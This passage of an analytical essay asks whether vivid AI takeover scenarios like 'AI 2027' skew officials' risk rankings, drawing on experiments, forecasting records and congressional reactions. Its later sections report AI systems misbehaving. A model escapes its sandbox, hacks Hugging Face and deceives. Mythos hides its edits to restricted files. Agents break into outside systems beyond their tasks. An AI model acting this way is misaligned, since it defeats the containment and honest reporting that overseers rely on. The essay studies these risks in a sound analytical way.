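In the science-funding experiment, the expert story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, while the personal stories were about delayed treatment. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from how hopeful the story was as well as whose life it was about. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of personal details, the opening and the co-writing. They measured closeness, the importance people gave the issue and their support for spending, but not how likely people thought a satellite attack was. They also took these measurements right after the writing, so how long the effects last is unknown.

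Participants' comments show that detail can work against a story. The 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and criticism. Some people thought it absurd in a life-or-death case, and others believed in the wait but not that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The satellite stories still changed attitudes more on average. In both experiments, some people got so interested in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy.

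Fiction can also change beliefs more than facts do. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. Learning about the law strengthened people's belief that the government responds to citizens by 0.07 standard deviations. Watching a short fictional story about climate campaigners as well strengthened it by 0.5 standard deviations and raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19%. A belief about how government behaves is closer to a probability estimate than concern is. But the story was about campaigners and the information was about a law, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail either.

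A true story can give people a good reason to change their minds. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups in which Americans turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. This convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the August groups, the firm replaced these citations with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most people hadn't heard of it, and Engagious reports that catastrophic risks then stopped seeming implausible to them.

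The firm had no control group, gives no figures for the change and rewrote other parts of the script at the same time. Even if the whole effect was real, it would not count as distortion. People had learned of a real event, and they should think an event more likely after hearing that a smaller version of it has occurred. The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is fictional, so it is not evidence of this kind.

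### Messages that move people to act

Officials often respond to public pressure, so a message could change how they rank risks even if they never read it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages are bad at creating that pressure. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to push for AI regulation.

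An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Vivid messages did not always do well. One in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health.

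Unlike the rating scales of Hoes and Gilardi, this method forces people to choose, but people ranked messages, not threats. A low score means that a message was less compelling than the other 17, not that it had no effect or that people thought extinction unlikely. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a similar result from Britain, where in March 2026 the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. Extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of any harm.

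Trippenbach and colleagues also think *AI 2027* is easy to dismiss because people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI research speeds itself up feels unrealistic. They add that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the researchers admit they have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. If they're right, though, public pressure would push officials towards jobs and children's safety, the opposite of what critics of the scenarios fear.

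Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested messages on officials themselves. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators, randomly varying the message. Some versions told a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, or about competition with China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only introduced the think tank. The stories got about 30% more engagement than the control, and the expert information did just as well.

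Engagement meant clicking a link, signing up for a webinar or attending one. Schiff and Schiff did not ask what legislators believed afterwards, and neither story was about a catastrophe. Legislators in states without AI laws engaged more, which again suggests that messages have most effect on people new to the issue. Legislators with more staff and resources also engaged more. The experiment found no evidence that stories engaged legislators more than fact sheets did.

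### An experiment that would isolate detail

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the amount of detail in an AI story while keeping its outcome the same. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They showed 960 Americans scenarios about an invented chatbot, with or without a description of how it failed, and asked how likely such failures were. But describing the failure also changed what people were judging, and the scenarios involved everyday uses, such as asking for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy.

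A suitable experiment would need four texts of equal length that all end with the same sentence, such as "AI systems take control from humanity by 2050."

| | Plain | With names, dates and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation of how it happens** | The outcome, plus neutral history of computing | Scenes from a researcher's working life, then the outcome |
| **Explanation of how it happens** | The steps in general terms | The same steps told as a story, as in *AI 2027* |

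Comparing the two plain texts would show what an explanation adds. A rise there might be reasonable, because readers may have learned of a route they hadn't considered. Comparing the two explanatory texts would show what names, dates and scenes add when the steps are the same. By the conjunction rule, such details can't make the outcome more likely, so a rise there would be the error critics suspect. Readers might still take the details as a sign that the author has inside knowledge. To prevent that, the researchers could tell everyone that a computer had picked the names and dates at random, much as Tversky and Koehler used phone numbers to choose the question.

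Afterwards, each person would estimate the chance of takeover by any route, and then the chance that events happen exactly as described. The first estimate would show whether the story changed the reader's view of takeover, and comparing the two would show whether the reader commits the conjunction fallacy. Half the people should answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", because that choice mattered so much in 2023. Everyone should also estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic and of a cyberattack on power grids, and then divide a fixed budget between these threats, takeover and biased loan decisions. The budget task would also test the distraction hypothesis.

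The experiment would have to be large to detect small effects. Ashkinaze and colleagues needed about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.1, each group would need nearly 1,600 people, or about 6,300 in total. Recruiting that many members of the public is easy enough, but recruiting that many officials is hard, so a version for legislative staff could detect only fairly big effects. The researchers should survey participants again a month later, because officials rarely set a budget the same day they read a story.

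Few volunteers would read 70 pages for a survey, so the story and the plain explanation would each be a page or two long. If the story raised estimates of takeover by any route above those from the plain explanation, link (b) of the charge would hold for texts of that length. If it raised only estimates of the exact path, the error would not change the ranking. It could also lower both estimates, as the complaints about the 14-month wait suggest it might. Testing *AI 2027* itself would mean paying a separate group to read all of it and comparing them with people paid to read something equally long about another threat.

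## Forecasting records: were the vivid scenarios wrong?

A story makes an official's ranking of risks worse only if it moves the ranking away from a better one. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so the ranking has to be compared with the best available estimates. The stories also include predictions about 2025 and 2026, which can now be checked.

### What a panel of forecasters expects

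The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

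Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An AI takeover was not among the leading causes.

The Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts answered for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers and the expected deaths if the catastrophe kills exactly 10% of 8 billion people.

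| By | Slow progress | Expected deaths | Rapid progress | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 640,000 | 1% | 8 million |
| 2050 | 1% | 8 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 2100 | 2% | 16 million | 10% | 80 million |

Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks rank highest by likelihood, with mass catastrophe far below them, but weighting by deaths reverses the order. A 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people means 31 expected deaths. To match the 8 million expected deaths by 2050 in the slow world, the likelier events would have to kill about 13 million people on average. So a reader who finishes *AI 2027* more worried about catastrophe than about cyberattacks ranks them in the order the experts' estimates imply, at least if deaths are what matter. An official who cares more about money, or about harms other than deaths, could reasonably keep the first order.

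These figures don't show how AI takeover ranks against other catastrophes, because the question covered any AI-related disaster on that scale, which could include a pandemic engineered with AI's help. The comparison that mattered most in the earlier invented example therefore remains open.

The share of catastrophic risk that experts attributed to AI depended on how fast they assumed it would progress. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

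*AI 2027* largely argues that AI progress will be rapid, so it could change an official's ranking of risks without causing a conjunction fallacy. On the experts' figures, an official who switched from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should multiply the chance of catastrophe by 5 for 2050 and by 12.5 for 2030. Both factors exceed the 2.5 that put takeover above an engineered pandemic in the invented example, though rapid progress would presumably make engineered pandemics more likely too. Whether the new ranking is better depends on whether progress really is rapid.

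### A ranking of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to producing a list an official might use. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts read each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that can't be counted, such as the collapse of democracy.

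The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks 21%, the concentration of power 18%, and false information 12.8%. AI misalignment, the risk at the centre of the race ending, got about 17%. It was not among the five risks rated most severe, but the averages for those five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the exact order means little.

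Saeri and colleagues' probabilities look high beside the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major AI harm event, if one happens by 2050, happens by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031 for all kinds of AI harm together, with a threshold of only 50 deaths. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap is probably because Saeri and colleagues counted harms such as the loss of democratic norms and reported averages instead of medians. But they also asked separately about 24 specific risks, and unpacking a category this way tends to raise estimates. A takeover story has some of the same effect, so this list is not a neutral standard to judge it by.

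The experts also picked the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI came 8th by that measure and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain the difference, or that experts were worried about something the severity scale left out. If salience is the explanation, it raised the ranking of an everyday harm.

### Percentages and odds

All these rankings require people to turn a sense of danger into a number, and the form of the question can greatly change that number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey of the public, the 750,000-fold gap between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds was for extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the median answer was 2% when people answered in percentages and one in 30 million when they answered in odds, a 600,000-fold gap.

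The two versions differed in more than format, because people who answered in odds first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. Those examples may have lowered answers, and a percentage scale may raise them because most people rarely use a percentage below 1. The survey can't show which answer was closer to the truth or whether most of the public had a stable opinion.

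The Institute tested the odds version on the public, not on the experts and superforecasters in its tournament, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%. People who have thought about the question for years are probably harder to sway. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among the Institute's topics for further research.

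If the experts' 2050 figure for the slow world is a hundred times too high, the expected toll falls from 8 million to 80,000, still far more than the 31 for infrastructure errors. If it is 600,000 times too high, the toll falls to about 13 and infrastructure errors rank higher. So catastrophe ranks above infrastructure errors unless the estimate undergoes a change as extreme as the public's. The ranking of takeover against an engineered pandemic is much more fragile. It flips at a factor of 2.5, though none of the AI messages that researchers have tested raised average estimates by a factor of more than about 1.5.

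### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Collier (2026) went through it with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Much of it held up. He had predicted that by 2023 AI companies would be earning enough to cover training costs of over $100 million, and they were. He also predicted a fight between the United States and China over chips, which began in 2022, two years earlier than he expected. He expected companies in 2025 to lose interest in simply making models bigger and to concentrate on making them work for longer, in teams he called bureaucracies. He expected AI assistants to arrive properly in 2026. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

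He was wrong about how quickly companies could build chip factories, and the chip shortage he expected to ease in 2024 got worse. His biggest miss was predicting that a flood of AI propaganda and censorship would split Americans into separate internets by 2026, one for liberals and one for conservatives. He now says he was probably wrong about this, but that the effect of bots is hard to measure from outside.

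He correctly predicted AI agents but was wrong about how companies would develop them. He thought companies would train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead. Anyone who had judged his whole forecast by the Diplomacy step would have rejected it and missed the correct prediction about agents.

One accurate essay is weak evidence about scenarios in general. Many people wrote stories about AI in 2021, and this one gets attention because its predictions held up well. It also ends in 2026, before any catastrophe, so its record is not direct evidence of how well Kokotajlo can predict one.

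### The grades for AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, compares how far each measure moved with how far the project had predicted it would move. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
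| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date its valuation reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast for the software test was the clearest failure. The best score was 72% when the team made the prediction, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of what they had forecast.

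The 65% depends on how the team averaged. Weighting the 15 numerical predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the team thought this gave the topic too much weight. The team also judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but admitted that some were already true when written.

In August 2026 the same group published a second grading, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which puts progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace and uses 75% as a single figure. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the team dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 software score that had done badly. The update also reports several misses. The story has China merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, and there is no sign that this has happened. AI companies are less secure against intruders than the story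 supposed. The largest error was in public concern about AI, which barely moved on the survey the team had chosen, though they think they may have picked a poor measure.

Kokotajlo uses the grade to revise the scenario's dates. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates assume that the remaining events happen in the same order, only more slowly, which nobody has been able to check yet.

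FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed a more cautious timeline to *AI 2027* and thought the scenario farfetched. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists what had come true by April 2026. In the scenario, a model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported the same about its Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws, and limited access to about 40 organisations. The government in the scenario also grows suspicious of people who care about AI safety. In February 2026 the American defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some military terms, though a federal judge blocked the order.

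The match with the Pentagon dispute is fairly loose. In the story, a company sidelines some of its own staff in May 2027, whereas the government actually blacklisted a whole company a year earlier. When a scenario has hundreds of details, many will resemble something in the news, and FutureSearch did not count the ones that didn't. It acknowledged that this makes stories hard to score, and noted China's absence from events. Despite the parallels, it moved its median date for a superhuman programmer by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

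### Cautious forecasters also missed

A scenario that runs a third too fast could still be more accurate than the alternatives, so it needs to be compared with other forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

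These forecasters underestimated some changes but overestimated others. For example, they expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram or less in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and neither group did better than a rule that extended the current trend.

People who expected fast AI progress also underestimated some of it. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the AI Futures Project to review 421 people's predictions about 2025. Three-quarters of these forecasters gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like extinction.

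| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on software bug fixes | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and chemical weapons, which it did. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

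The survey gave people a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date, which may explain part of the revenue miss. But Epoch AI calculated that, starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, even people who expected revenue to triple in a year would have forecast only about $19 billion.

Forecasters also now expect human-level AI sooner than they did. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of another detailed forecast from 2024, estimates that expert medians moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. This estimate is approximate because definitions vary between surveys.

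An official who relied on *AI 2027* in April 2025 would have expected AI to progress faster than it did, while one who relied on the tournament's superforecasters would have expected it to progress more slowly. The first official could have corrected for part of the error, since the scenario's authors had said they expected progress to be somewhat slower than they described.

### From the early steps to the last one

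The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event that anyone has graded so far, because the story splits only late in 2027. Even if every prediction for 2025 and 2026 proved correct, that record would fit both endings equally well.

The grades can shift belief towards rapid progress. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of the Institute's rapid world and an 80% chance of the slow one, ignoring anything in between. Using the experts' figures, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1.8%. If the events of 2025 and 2026 were three times as likely in the rapid world as in the slow one, the chance of rapid progress should rise to 43%, and the chance of catastrophe to 2.7%. Raising the estimate of catastrophe by about half would be a sensible response to the evidence. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 5%, the experts' figure for the rapid world.

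To go higher, an official would need evidence about the later steps, such as whether very capable AIs come to pursue goals their makers did not intend, and whether companies and governments would notice and stop them. Test scores and revenue are weak evidence about these steps. The safety findings from Mythos are more relevant. In one test, the model found a way to edit restricted files, then hid its changes from the record without being told to. That is some evidence of a model behaving badly, but far from evidence of one plotting against humanity.

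The political predictions are especially worrying because the scenarios' last steps depend on politics as much as on technology. Kokotajlo overestimated propaganda in 2021, his team expected China to act sooner than it did, and both they and the people in Epoch AI's review expected more public alarm than there was. If similar errors affect the predictions for 2027 and beyond, it isn't clear whether the real risk would be higher or lower than the scenarios suggest. If China races less than predicted, there could be more time for safety work, but an unconcerned public would put less pressure on anyone to do it.

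Kokotajlo also told Collier that *AI 2027* may be harder to get right than his 2021 essay because it has to predict more changes in the technology. The essay had to predict a few, from text predictors to chatbots to agents. The changes in *AI 2027* include AI that learns continuously and an explosion in the pace of research. He agreed that "each layer of speculation you add to the story reduces the probability". When Collier asked how much his good record should count, he said it should count for something, but not infinitely much.

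The tournament data allow a direct test of whether being right about the near future makes someone more credible about the distant future. The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate short-run forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The questions also covered climate technology and nuclear weapons, so a good score did not necessarily mean that someone had been right about AI.

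In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the specialists were more pessimistic about AI than the superforecasters. The two groups exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to be persuasive, but neither changed the other's views much. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* attributes debates like this to the lack of reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. Forecasting tournaments can track the events that might lead to a catastrophe, but this helps only people who agree on what those events are.

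The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. The Institute should then be able to see whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who don't. If the faster timelines are right, officials will have to rank the risks before then.

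## What officials did after meeting AI scenarios, and earlier cases with known outcomes

The evidence on whether scenarios have changed what governments do comes from a handful of episodes in which officials came across a story about AI and then said or did something. The experiments and forecasting records don't answer this question. During the same months, the officials also heard warnings from people inside the AI companies, saw what new models could do, and learned that AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Any of these could have changed their priorities, so the order of events and the reasons the officials gave matter.

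### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Officials were getting more worried about AI well before *AI 2027* came out. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
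|---|---|---|
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Most of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarization (59%). Majorities also expected weaker data security and threats to American democracy. These are mostly immediate harms, so the officials' initial concerns were closer to those of *Nature*'s editors than to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

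Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT. One possible influence is the one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the survey, 52% of officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. In the message experiments, people who knew little about a subject usually changed their minds the most, so many of these officials may have been easy to influence.

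The number of AI bills was also already rising. Members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, of which 14 became law that year. Anyone who attributes a rise in AI bills after April 2025 to a story has to account for the earlier increase and for the fact that most bills never become law.

### What Vance said about AI 2027

Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 Douthat asked him how much he worried about the downsides of AI. Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs, saying that there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine arrived and that truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher wages. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and losing interest in other people. He also worried about a world without cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account is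 safe, and about AI disrupting communications in space.

Vance mentioned only then that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He thought the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and hoped the Pope would.

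This is good evidence that he read the story but poor evidence that it changed how he ranked risks. He did not list a takeover among his worries, and his view of AI's effect on jobs was far from that of *AI 2027*, in which AI replaces a great many workers. But Douthat had asked about downsides "not even on the apocalyptic scale", which steered him away from takeover. His answer about China fits a story about a race with a Chinese company, but it also fits what politicians in both parties had said for years. Nobody had asked him the same questions before he read *AI 2027*.

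Kokotajlo does not seem to expect officials to change course. When his group's *AI 2040* proposed delaying superintelligence, he told Axios' *First look* that it was good to recommend the right thing even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

### The Matrix at a hearing on China

On 25 June 2025, a month after Vance's interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened it by describing "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, spoke next. He presented a series of exhibits and, near the end, showed a scene from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity.

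He began with a woman who had regained the ability to speak with the help of AI. He then moved on to a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, a picture of the head of Huawei with Xi Jinping, and a news report about a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. After the film clip, he said the rogue army in it was a form of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). He said China was making an all-out push to dominate this technology and would use it to "surveil and suppress us at every turn".

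In the film, nobody controls the machines. Krishnamoorthi turned that into a warning about who would control them, a threat that calls for a different policy. The usual response to a rival is to speed up, while the usual response to a loss of control is to slow down or test more. He did return to the loss of control, saying that nobody, American or Chinese, should release such a system until it was known to be safe.

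The clip can't have caused the bills he backed. At most, it helped him promote ideas he already had. He and Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, that same day, so the bill was already written. He was also already working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require advanced AI to follow human values and the law.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued for worrying about AI takeover without citing a film. He told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and another, "humanity against time", towards superintelligence. He asked for a classified programme to test models for loss of control. Another witness that morning, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, warned that the country could fail if it listened to its fears and let China overtake it.

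### Mythos: a demonstrated capability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious software flaws. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House subcommittee held on 16 April. Many of the lawmakers worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill everyone but that the government should fund safety research seriously.

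The other questions covered federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people, energy use, and AI that might refuse on moral grounds to help the military kill. At this meeting at least, talk of destruction did not displace discussion of immediate harms.

A month later, on 13 May, 35 House members led by Republican Bob Latta and Democrat Doris Matsui responded more specifically. They wrote to the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, asking him to bring agencies and companies together to prepare for a flood of newly discovered software flaws. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*, they named Mythos as the immediate reason. The footnotes in the copy published by Latta's office cite reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had warned bank chiefs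 about Anthropic's model, and that Japan had set up a task force to protect its financial system.

The case for Mythos as a trigger is strong. The lawmakers named it, and their letter followed within weeks. They asked for a plan to fix flaws, which makes sense as a response to a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them, even without a story to connect the two. But the letter probably did not set White House policy in motion, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was already weighing action on AI cybersecurity and frontier models, and that internal disagreements had delayed it.

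Mythos also led some people to think about dangers it had not demonstrated. In a letter on 14 May, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, called the model "an excellent opportunity" to look again at AI policy and asked how the government could learn to assess AI for military uses, automated AI research and loss of control (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). The characters in *AI 2027* worry about the same things, but AI companies' safety policies also cover them, so the overlap does not show that Banks or his staff had read the scenario.

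In *AI 2027* too, it is a hacking capability that moves AI up the government's list of priorities.

### The Hugging Face attack: an incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, first in April, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office.

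Requests for action came quickly. In a letter dated 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the administration to investigate the Hugging Face attack with independent auditors. On 10 August, a group of lawmakers cited the break-ins as their reason for asking the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to hold immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The lawmakers wrote a month before the warning that most people associate with the panic in Congress.

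Lawmakers were still citing the attack in November. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a group to work on AI safety and referred to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders listed catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security as dangers. The incident seems to have given politicians of both parties a public reason to discuss losing control of AI, which years of takeover scenarios had not.

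Politicians' stated reasons aren't always their real ones. A politician who had been worried since reading *AI 2027* would still prefer to cite a real hack, because it sounds more respectable than a story. The story could also have made the hack easier to interpret, so that officials who knew it saw a step towards AI takeover where others saw an ordinary hack.

### Coxon's warning

Researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and posted on X on 8 September 2026 that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days.

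Their proposals differed. Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Bernie Sanders said that he and Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan special committee on AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked for prudence so that AI could still flourish.

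The people who controlled the legislative timetable did not act. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill about data centres. He gave no sign of wanting anything broader. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to back a special committee. According to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction.

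The warning did not persuade every Democrat either. The senior Democrat on one committee thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Readers in the Oxford experiment likewise found the fearful article less credible than the others. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. A vote for that committee would therefore have been weak evidence that a member ranked extinction risk higher than before.

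Coxon's post gave an outcome and a deadline but, unlike a scenario, had no path, no characters and no account of how anyone would die. It still produced a bigger rush of proposals in a week than *AI 2027* had produced in 17 months, which counts against the idea that narrative detail is what moves politicians. But Coxon did have inside knowledge, and he gave up his shares in the company. Both are sensible reasons to take a warning more seriously, though they show only that he was sincere and don't establish that he was right.

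The post's effect is also hard to separate from that of the break-ins. The day after the post appeared, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached outside systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More disclosures followed all month, including that OpenAI agents had entered American and Australian government websites. On 17 September a bipartisan group of House members called for immediate action, and *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) connects their call to the Hugging Face breach.

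### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. The text of his testimony (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) does not mention *AI 2027*. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI employee whose job had included forecasting AI, and argued mostly from the Hugging Face attack.

About a thousand AI agents had taken part, he said, and companies that automate their research would have groups hundreds of times larger. The agents knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks, although they had reasonable scores on tests of their alignment (whether an AI pursues the goals its makers intend). He feared that if the same thing happened in a year or two, nobody would notice until it was too late. He estimated a chance of about 50% that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028.

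That argument has the same broad steps as *AI 2027*: AI does the research, people lose track of it, and it hides its real aims. He left out the invented companies, the spies and the bioweapon, so the senators heard something close to the general version of the story, which has fewer steps that can fail. His one vivid comparison was about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which had six days on site and could investigate only one of several incidents. He compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to look into one death while the park refused to discuss its other dinosaur escapes.

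Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency from AI companies and less computing power for AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for this research, and suggested something like 10%. By December, a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have let a federal agency limit how fast companies increase a model's capabilities or the resources that go into developing it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development.

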